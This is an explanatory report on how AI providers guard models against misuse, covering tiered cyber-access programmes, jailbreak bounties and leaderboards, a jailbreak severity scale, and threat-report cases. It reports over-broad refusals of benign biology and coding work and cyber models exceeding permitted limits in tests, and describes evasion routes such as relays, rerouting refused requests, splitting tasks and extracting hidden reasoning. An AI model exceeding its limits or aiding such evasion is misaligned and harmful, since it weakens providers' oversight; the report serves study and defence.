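Fable and Mythos have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos to vetted users with looser ones. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says the safeguards are the reason it can offer Fable to everyone. Because the weights are the same, anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos.

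Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. The programme began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including large technology and financial firms, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more, across more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the release of Mythos 5 to this group as a collaboration with the US government.

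In October 2026 Anthropic opened a wider route by dividing its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
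| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The requirements get stricter with each tier. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must show evidence such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent report or client reference. Testers who work alone cannot apply for this tier, regardless of skill.

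Anthropic alone decides who gets access to the first two tiers, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without needing new approval for current models. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or the mass destruction of data.

The programme also has rules to limit the use of stolen credentials. API keys for the Defense Access tier currently expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the tier will not allow API keys. Under the seven-day limit, the French-speaking activist who ran his campaign for a month on stolen keys would have had to keep finding new ones.

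Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate permission for each service or product. In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work. With Defense Access, a firm can also apply to offer a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet allow products that let outside customers prompt the less restricted model. Its own vulnerability scanner, Claude Security, uses Mythos and is available to any business on its Enterprise plan, even one that has not joined the programme. These customers get much of the benefit of Mythos for defence but cannot give it arbitrary instructions.

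### OpenAI's programme for defenders

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it expanded the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). OpenAI also warned that it might limit customers' use of its more permissive models where it could not see who was making a request or why, as can happen on other companies' platforms.

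The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This tier makes some general models less likely to refuse work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity, so the company varies the model as well as the filters around it.

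UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95% of requests for advanced offensive tasks such as chaining exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% and Daybreak Blue completed 2%, so approval for Blue makes almost no difference for these tasks.

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, and since September 2026 they have had to protect their accounts with a physical security key. Only organisations can apply for Red. After approval, OpenAI keeps the reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects. Approved organisations may not resell their access or use it to serve customers. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

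The strictest conditions apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected Red customers on 5 November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Customers need separate approval for this model and by default can use its API only from approved networks. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do.

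Daybreak approval does not exempt a customer from data retention. Customers with a separate exemption generally need an additional arrangement, Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber.

Vetting customers cannot remove all the risk of a less restricted model, because the model may exceed its permitted limits even when the customer is honest. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports OpenAI's warning that such models carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. In graded runs without the usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber went outside its permitted limits 5.51% of the time, and GPT-6 Cyber did so 0.07% of the time.

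Customers can also lose access through no fault of their own. After making an error, OpenAI asked some Daybreak Blue users to verify themselves again and told them that reapplying did not guarantee restored access.

### Grading a jailbreak

Providers and governments also need to agree on how serious a failed safeguard is. The lack of a common standard became a problem in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led to the US order against Fable 5. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (none or informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

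An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools she already has.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

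The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. The assessor can raise that level, for example if no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in the same way today would score zero, because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it.

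This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. But like any measure of marginal risk, the score depends on the baseline, which here is someone's judgement of what other tools can do, so Anthropic and the government could follow the same procedure and still disagree on the score.

The scale is still a draft, but Anthropic already uses its terms. In its September system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though someone may have found less serious ones.

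### What the law requires

Providers design most of these measures themselves. The main law that requires them to manage misuse is the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. These providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. The Act does not specifically require identity checks, classifiers or limits on who may be a customer.

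The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, gives more detail. Its examples of suitable measures include filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, and limiting API access to vetted users. A provider that does not follow the Code must show compliance in some other way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act itself gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive prevention.

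Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this arrangement suits AI agents. They argue that the Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for systems that use outside tools and act over long periods. They also worry that providers have wide discretion and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to check them.

Anthropic publishes a single compliance framework for the EU rules and for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The company has promised the US government early access to important new models so that officials can test their safeguards. It is also working towards a voluntary industry standard and has called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

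Published rules are good evidence of what a provider intends, but practice can differ. Anthropic lists reverse-engineering malware as benign for Fable 5, yet it warned on its October help page that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis by users outside the verification programme. Both companies warn that approved customers may still have requests refused. Applicants for Anthropic's higher tiers vouch for many of their own security controls. The companies' counts of blocked requests leave out every harmful request that the classifiers missed. Estimating how many get through requires sending harmful requests on purpose and counting how many the model answers.

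## Controlled tests of API safeguards

In red teaming, a company or government recruits people to attack a system under agreed conditions and records how long they take and what they get out of it. The outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill, the time they have and the definition of success, so a report that no jailbreak was found means little unless it states all three.

Most of these tests look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need correct, detailed answers to many questions, so one lucky answer would not help much. They also could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

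### Anthropic's bounties of 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that the company trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The testers had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win the full $15,000 prize, a tester had to find a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

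Nobody managed it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same trial, reports 183 active participants over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The prototype did leak some harmful information. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best tester still got answers to six of the ten questions.

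The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a version that refused fewer of them and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. The system held for five days, and then four people got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

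Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could find out only by following the instructions. The company also left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week and has no reason to report what they find.

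### Testing the successors

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of the classifiers in similar bounties. Testers again had to get answers to eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The researchers also counted lesser successes, which they call high-risk vulnerabilities, where an attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions.

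| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Live traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5% |

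Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. The bounty result overstated the third system's robustness, because expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The production version may well be harder to break than the previous generation, but the bounty is only modest evidence of this because the counts are small. If attempts on it had the same chance of success as attempts on the older system, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of no more than one. They would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with about a 32% chance of none. The evidence that the production version is much cheaper to run is far stronger.

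A successful jailbreak can also make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They expect attackers to find jailbreaks that degrade the model less, since the loss varied so much between the two.

### Hours of expert work

Public bounties attract people of very mixed ability, whereas the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses its own specialists and records how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gave a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by institute researcher Davies (2025), put the times at 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. The institute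 had nevertheless broken every system it tested.

The improvement did not extend to every topic. Davies reported that it took about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. He also found that more capable models were hardly any harder to break, with general ability explaining only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He credited the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

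Those hours were mostly manual work, and automation may reduce them. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generated universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to CNAS (2026), closed models had previously been hard to break because attackers could not see their internal parameters.

### The same attacks on four models

A company's test of its own safeguards gives little basis for comparing them with a competitor's. In July 2026 the non-profit research group FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, that software can combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and another 500 assembled by experts. They counted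 an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, four concerning weapons and one concerning cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
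| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) emphasises that an attacker refused by one model will probably try another, so the public's protection depends largely on the widely available model with the weakest safeguards. This seems right as long as that model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose. The dollar figures are estimates of the cost of searching with this toolkit, and FAR.AI warns against reading them as market prices.

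Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could still be breakable despite their scores of zero. If the random attacks were a fair sample, up to about 0.3% of the combinations, or some 300,000 attacks, could work even though none of the 1,000 tested did. FAR.AI also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, including the UK institute's automated technique, because they are more complex and expensive. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence that the other two models are weak than that these two are strong.

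### Bounties and official tests in 2026

Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic attacked it internally, ran an external bug bounty and had the UK institute test it. In its system card, Anthropic concluded that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, had tested both the original safeguards and a revised set and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic didn't report how many hours CAISI spent or what it counted as success, so CAISI's assessment is an expert opinion backed by much less detail than the numbers from the earlier bounties.

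One difficulty in testing safeguards is deciding what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported in June that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, saying that a true one would have to give meaningful help with something like developing a bioweapon. Both accounts could be accurate, since the model may have discussed subjects the hacker expected it to refuse without providing anything Anthropic considers dangerous.

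A bounty result also applies only to the product that people tested. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, which offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get past all five safety questions without triggering moderation. Testing ran from late April to late July, and only in the Codex desktop program. Even if nobody won, a customer would learn little about the same model's safeguards in the API or ChatGPT.

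### Detection beside false alarms

A filter that blocked every request would stop every attack, so a detection rate is informative only alongside a measure of how much the filter disrupts ordinary users. Providers often report detection rates more precisely than this disruption.

| Safeguard | Attacks that failed | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, early 2025 | 95.6% of 10,000 machine-written attacks | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
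| Experimental classifier that reads Claude Sonnet 4's internal signals, 2026 | About 98.6% of some 7,000 recorded attacks | 0.1% of ordinary chats refused |
| Fable 5's revised classifier, June 2026 | Over 99% of attempts with one technique, which Amazon had reported | More false alarms in coding and debugging |
| GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals, September 2026 | 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak tests | Some legitimate work slowed or stopped |

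Each company chose its own attacks, so the rows are not a ranking. The Fable 5 figure, for example, covers a single known technique, which is much easier to block than an unfamiliar one. The recorded attacks in the second row could not adapt to the classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate how many attacks succeed.

The rate for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which gives 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests. The share of attacks that the model itself failed to refuse therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers, so fewer attacks should succeed against the whole system than against the model alone. It warned that the launch safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, but did not say how much. In a later overview, OpenAI reported that Astra handled unsafe requests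 better than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones.

Anthropic's own tests on live traffic are better evidence about ordinary users than any of these. The production classifiers refused 0.05% of requests, or 5,000 in every 10 million, and some of the refused requests may have been harmful. But those classifiers look only for weapons. If refusals were independent, a session of 20 requests would have about a 1% chance of an interruption, while Anthropic's figure for Fable 5's wider safeguards was less than 5%. Much of the difference probably comes from cybersecurity. Biologists have had trouble too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model.

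### Breakable, but at a higher price

Testers have found jailbreaks for nearly every system they attacked for long enough, but finding one for the best systems now takes much longer than it used to.

A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose that an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour of work. Then:

chance of success = 1 − e^(−hours spent ÷ average hours needed)

The table applies this to the two times from the UK institute and to a hypothetical system that takes 1,736 hours on average, the total effort in Anthropic's latest bounty. The right-hand column corresponds to roughly ten people working full time for three months.

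| Average time needed | 1 hour of work | 40 hours | 5,200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 7 hours | 13% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 1,736 hours | 0.06% | 2.3% | 95% |

Raising the average time needed to break the safeguards from 10 minutes to 7 hours would stop most people who give up after an hour, but not a specialist with a free week. Raising it to 1,736 hours would usually stop the specialist too, but would hardly hinder a well-funded team.

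For novices, the price matters most. They also need more time than the experts whose tests produced these figures, and a live service might ban them before they finished. A novice could instead copy someone else's jailbreak in minutes. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because providers patch the widely circulated ones. The researchers had to adapt most of the jailbreaks they used. Protection against novices therefore depends partly on how quickly a provider learns of a new jailbreak and fixes it.

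A determined team can still get through, which matters more when the attacker is a state. An intelligence agency can pay ten specialists for three months, and it would have every reason to keep a working jailbreak secret so that the provider couldn't patch it. How much it would gain depends on the subject. A state weapons programme already employs scientists, so a jailbroken model that answers badly may be of little use to it. The agency would probably gain more in cybersecurity, since Anthropic considers the model behind Fable 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people.

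### Work divided into harmless-looking parts

Even a safeguard that takes thousands of hours to break may miss harm when a user divides a project into requests that each look innocent. Cunningham and colleagues measured a limited version of this problem. The previous generation of classifiers judged questions and answers separately, which testers exploited. Judging them together cut the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts.

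Longer conversations can change the results of safeguard tests considerably. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the networking company Cisco, tested closed models with both single prompts and exchanges of several turns. The two methods ranked the models differently, so a company that chose a model by its single-prompt score might not get the one that holds up best in use. OpenAI says that Astra resists jailbreaks better over long tasks, and that the company's monitoring now covers more of high-risk users' activity across conversations.

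Misuse is harder to detect when a user divides the work among several providers, because no provider sees the whole project. Anthropic's bounties and FAR.AI's leaderboard test attacks on one model at a time, so they do not measure this. FAR.AI's results do show that a user who needed only one part of a project from a poorly guarded model could get it cheaply.

### Fine-tuning by customers

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own examples. The $200 experiment on Llama 2 Chat showed that this can weaken a model's trained refusals, but that model was downloadable. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published work on protein models that were also downloadable. It found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective and selective safeguard, but one that may not survive later fine-tuning.

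Such experiments probably overstate the danger on a commercial service, where the provider can inspect the customer's training examples and keep its separate classifiers running alongside the retrained model. But the bounties and the leaderboard tested models without customer fine-tuning, so their results do not carry over to retrained versions. A provider that offers fine-tuning would need to test those separately.

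### Topics with weaker protection

Providers have concentrated their safeguards on weapons and cyberattacks, and it can be much easier to get help with other kinds of harm. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested requests for help with surveillance, such as tracking individuals or planning covert monitoring. They used ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, logged out and with the default model.

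Hussain and Vincent found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests. When they repeated the 22 failed requests with a short standard opening added, 8 more succeeded. ChatGPT also helped with 40 of a separate set of 55 disguised requests, and 35 of those answers mentioned no legal or ethical concern and suggested no lawful alternative. The two sets described different scenarios, so the gap between 33 and 40 does not measure the effect of the disguise.

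| Kind of request | Substantive help | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of several kinds | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Planning surveillance infrastructure | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Targeting individuals | 12 of 17 | 71% |
| Inferring private information | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| Writing surveillance software | 11 of 17 | 65% |
| Planning automated surveillance | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 8 of 18 | 44% |

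Some of these tasks have lawful uses. A city's transport department could ask for help planning a camera network, and a provider that refused all such requests would frustrate many honest customers. Other requests were harder to defend. ChatGPT gave a detailed answer to one about hidden microphones in an apartment building, even though the request was not disguised.

The percentages for these prompts are a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance in general, because Hussain and Vincent refined the prompts by trying them on ChatGPT and ran each final version only once, apart from the repeated ones. Two AI judges agreed with the human labels between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, so the scoring seems fairly reliable. OpenAI does not disclose which model version the website uses, which makes the study hard to repeat. Its API filters may also differ from the website's, so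 the same requests sent through the API could be refused more or less often.

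## What providers and investigators see on live services

Researchers wrote the requests in all of these tests. Most of what is known about real offenders' requests comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have closed for misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI publish such reports regularly. The reports usually describe methods and targets in detail but often leave out how the company detected the misuse.

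### Five operations

Five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involve users with very different skills and aims. The most skilled was a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose agents rebuilt malware until security products stopped detecting it. The operator also used Claude to register web domains for deceptive emails, run commands inside victims' networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. One method was to break into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirect the guests' connections. Microsoft's security researchers described the same method in July 2026. Their report supports the account of the break-ins but does not show what Claude contributed.

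The French-speaking activist worked alone and wanted to expose people connected with a political movement. Claude helped him write and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. He broke into at least 14 of his 42 targets, then built a dark-web search engine where visitors could look up the movement's associates by name.

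A Chinese app studio used Claude to play most of the people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. The studio hired real people for video calls, which Claude could not do. A filter that judges one exchange at a time would have had little evidence of the scheme, because the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app and the charges and false advertising happened elsewhere.

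In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, working at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in barred regions access to American models. The platform sent their traffic through servers in the United States and a service that keeps no record of content. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Such research can help develop vaccines as well as weapons, and Anthropic does not treat the case as evidence of an imminent threat.

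The last user was a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic, who had Claude write pro-Russian news items for a local radio station. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It refused to name real people as militants, so the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

| Operation | How Anthropic noticed | How long it ran | What Anthropic did |
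|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | Not given | Not given | Disrupted it and published technical traces |
| Lone activist | Not given | A month on stolen keys | Disrupted it and published technical traces |
| Dating apps | Not given | At least two weeks | Closed the accounts and informed Apple, Google and other AI companies |
| Biology platform | A classifier blocked a request | Back within days of the first ban | Closed accounts, helped take down relays and informed authorities |
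| Radio propaganda | A tip from outside investigators | Not given | Closed the account and built automatic detection for similar ones |

In three of the five cases, outsiders cannot tell whether automatic monitoring, a human investigator or luck led Anthropic to the accounts. Its monitoring missed at least one daily operation, the propaganda case, until someone else pointed it out. A month is also a long time for an intruder to work unnoticed. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's API key for about three weeks.

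OpenAI's cases involve more ordinary fraud. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scams and covert influence campaigns, including one connected with what OpenAI calls China's "cyber special operations". Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) also reports fake legal services and notes that these operations use long-standing tactics. However, Anthropic (2025) had already found people with few technical skills developing ransomware, which would previously have taken them years of training.

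### A market in barred access

American providers' regional restrictions have created a trade in access to their models. A buyer in China changes one setting in her software to send requests to a relay, a middleman's server in another country. The relay forwards them to Anthropic through the middleman's account and returns the answers, so Anthropic sees only the relay's address. The buyer pays through WeChat or Alipay.

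Barred users of Claude often pay less than lawful customers. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who relied on informal conversations and desk research, reports that a buyer usually pays one yuan (about 14 US cents) for tokens that officially cost a dollar, a discount of around 86%. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90%, based on the security company Okta's own investigation. Smuggled chips, by contrast, can cost up to twice the manufacturer's price.

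Relays can charge so little because they pay little or nothing for much of what they sell. Some register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new users, or divide one $200 subscription among several buyers. Kirk describes a service called Poison Claude that stockpiles $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business. Its operators' configuration error revealed nearly 900 active users. Other relays claim credits meant for start-ups, which at Google can reach $350,000. Even resold at a tenth of its face value, one such credit would bring in $35,000. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found two more sources of access, stolen credit cards and companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots.

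Stolen credentials are another source of access. In August 2026, Okta analysed data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It found dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens, which keep a user logged in and let a thief in without a password. The victims pay for what the thieves use. One software architect received a bill for $25,000, and an organisation lost nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. Okta sells protection against such theft, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but these are first-hand findings.

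Identity checks raise the cost of a false account, though perhaps not by much. Since April 2026 Anthropic has required some users to show an identity document and take a live selfie. Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries to recruit real people to pass such checks. She compares this with an earlier black market in iris scans for the Worldcoin identity project, where a scan sold for under $30. If passing an identity check costs about the same, it would add little to the cost of an account that a relay uses heavily, but it would matter more to a free-trial scheme that earns $5 per account. Kirk's team logged over 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for a video company's free trials, from 251 internet addresses.

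A ban has a similarly limited effect. Qian estimates that suppliers can set up a new relay within hours of losing one, and the biology platform's return within days fits that estimate. Relays also make it harder to judge an account by its history, because they combine the activity of many customers. One account that Anthropic investigated looked like a single user but was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus.

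It is not clear that the market has reached the most restricted models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group had already tricked one AI vendor's automated evaluation system into handing over ordinary production keys, but every attempt on the unreleased model failed. This is only modest evidence for limiting such models to a few users, because Anthropic may have missed a successful attempt.

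### Whether relays sell what they advertise

A buyer cannot see which model answers her requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited services of this kind, which they call shadow APIs. They began with 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences. All 92 used language models through an API, and 21 used at least one shadow API. By tracing the shadow APIs' addresses through public code, they found 17 services and 187 papers linked to them, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

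The team then tested eight models on each of three popular services. It sent each combination a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. When the team tried this on six services of its own, the method wrongly flagged services that supplied the correct model 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests would produce fewer than one false flag on average.

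Some of the mismatches look like fraud. Two services sold GPT-5 but gave answers resembling those of GLM-4, a small model that anyone can download. But in four of the 11, the answers seemed to come from a newer or larger model than the buyer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which saves the seller nothing. The method may confuse closely related models, or some operators may be careless. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have established intent.

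In the audit's most striking result, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three services. Qian cites this as evidence of model swapping, but the model's fingerprint matched on all three, which makes the gap hard to explain. The services may have run the right model with different settings, or shared a faulty supplier. The results apply only to these three services, all of which could have changed since.

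People with harmful aims can't rely on a relay to provide a less guarded model. With one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the relays, although the lower score could also come from a less capable model giving worse answers. Some sellers target their own customers. One group that Anthropic investigated advertised cheap Claude access, passed the requests to a different model and installed software that stole customers' real Claude credentials.

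### Copying models through false accounts

Relays also serve companies that want to train their own models on Claude's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

Anthropic next accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. The table's figures from that letter come from Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, and the rest come from Anthropic's September publication.

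| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September) | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
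| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so their totals cannot be added. If both counts are complete, subtracting the first from the second leaves at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That would mean Alibaba's traffic more than tripled around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate. Alternatively, the first count may have missed traffic that Anthropic found later. Anthropic does report that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second.

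Spreading requests over many accounts makes them hard to notice. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day from each, which is less than many honest programmers send. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts belong to the same network and tries to attribute the whole network to one organisation.

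The copying companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before an answer. Customers get a summary of the reasoning and a code, called a thinking signature, that lets the API find the full version when the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from altering the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, a common step in such extraction.

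Customers who thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's model, were allegedly getting Claude's answers. One of them, probably connected with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person and asked whether he was behaving abnormally. A rule meant to keep such users away from Claude did not stop the request from reaching it, and an American company could read it.

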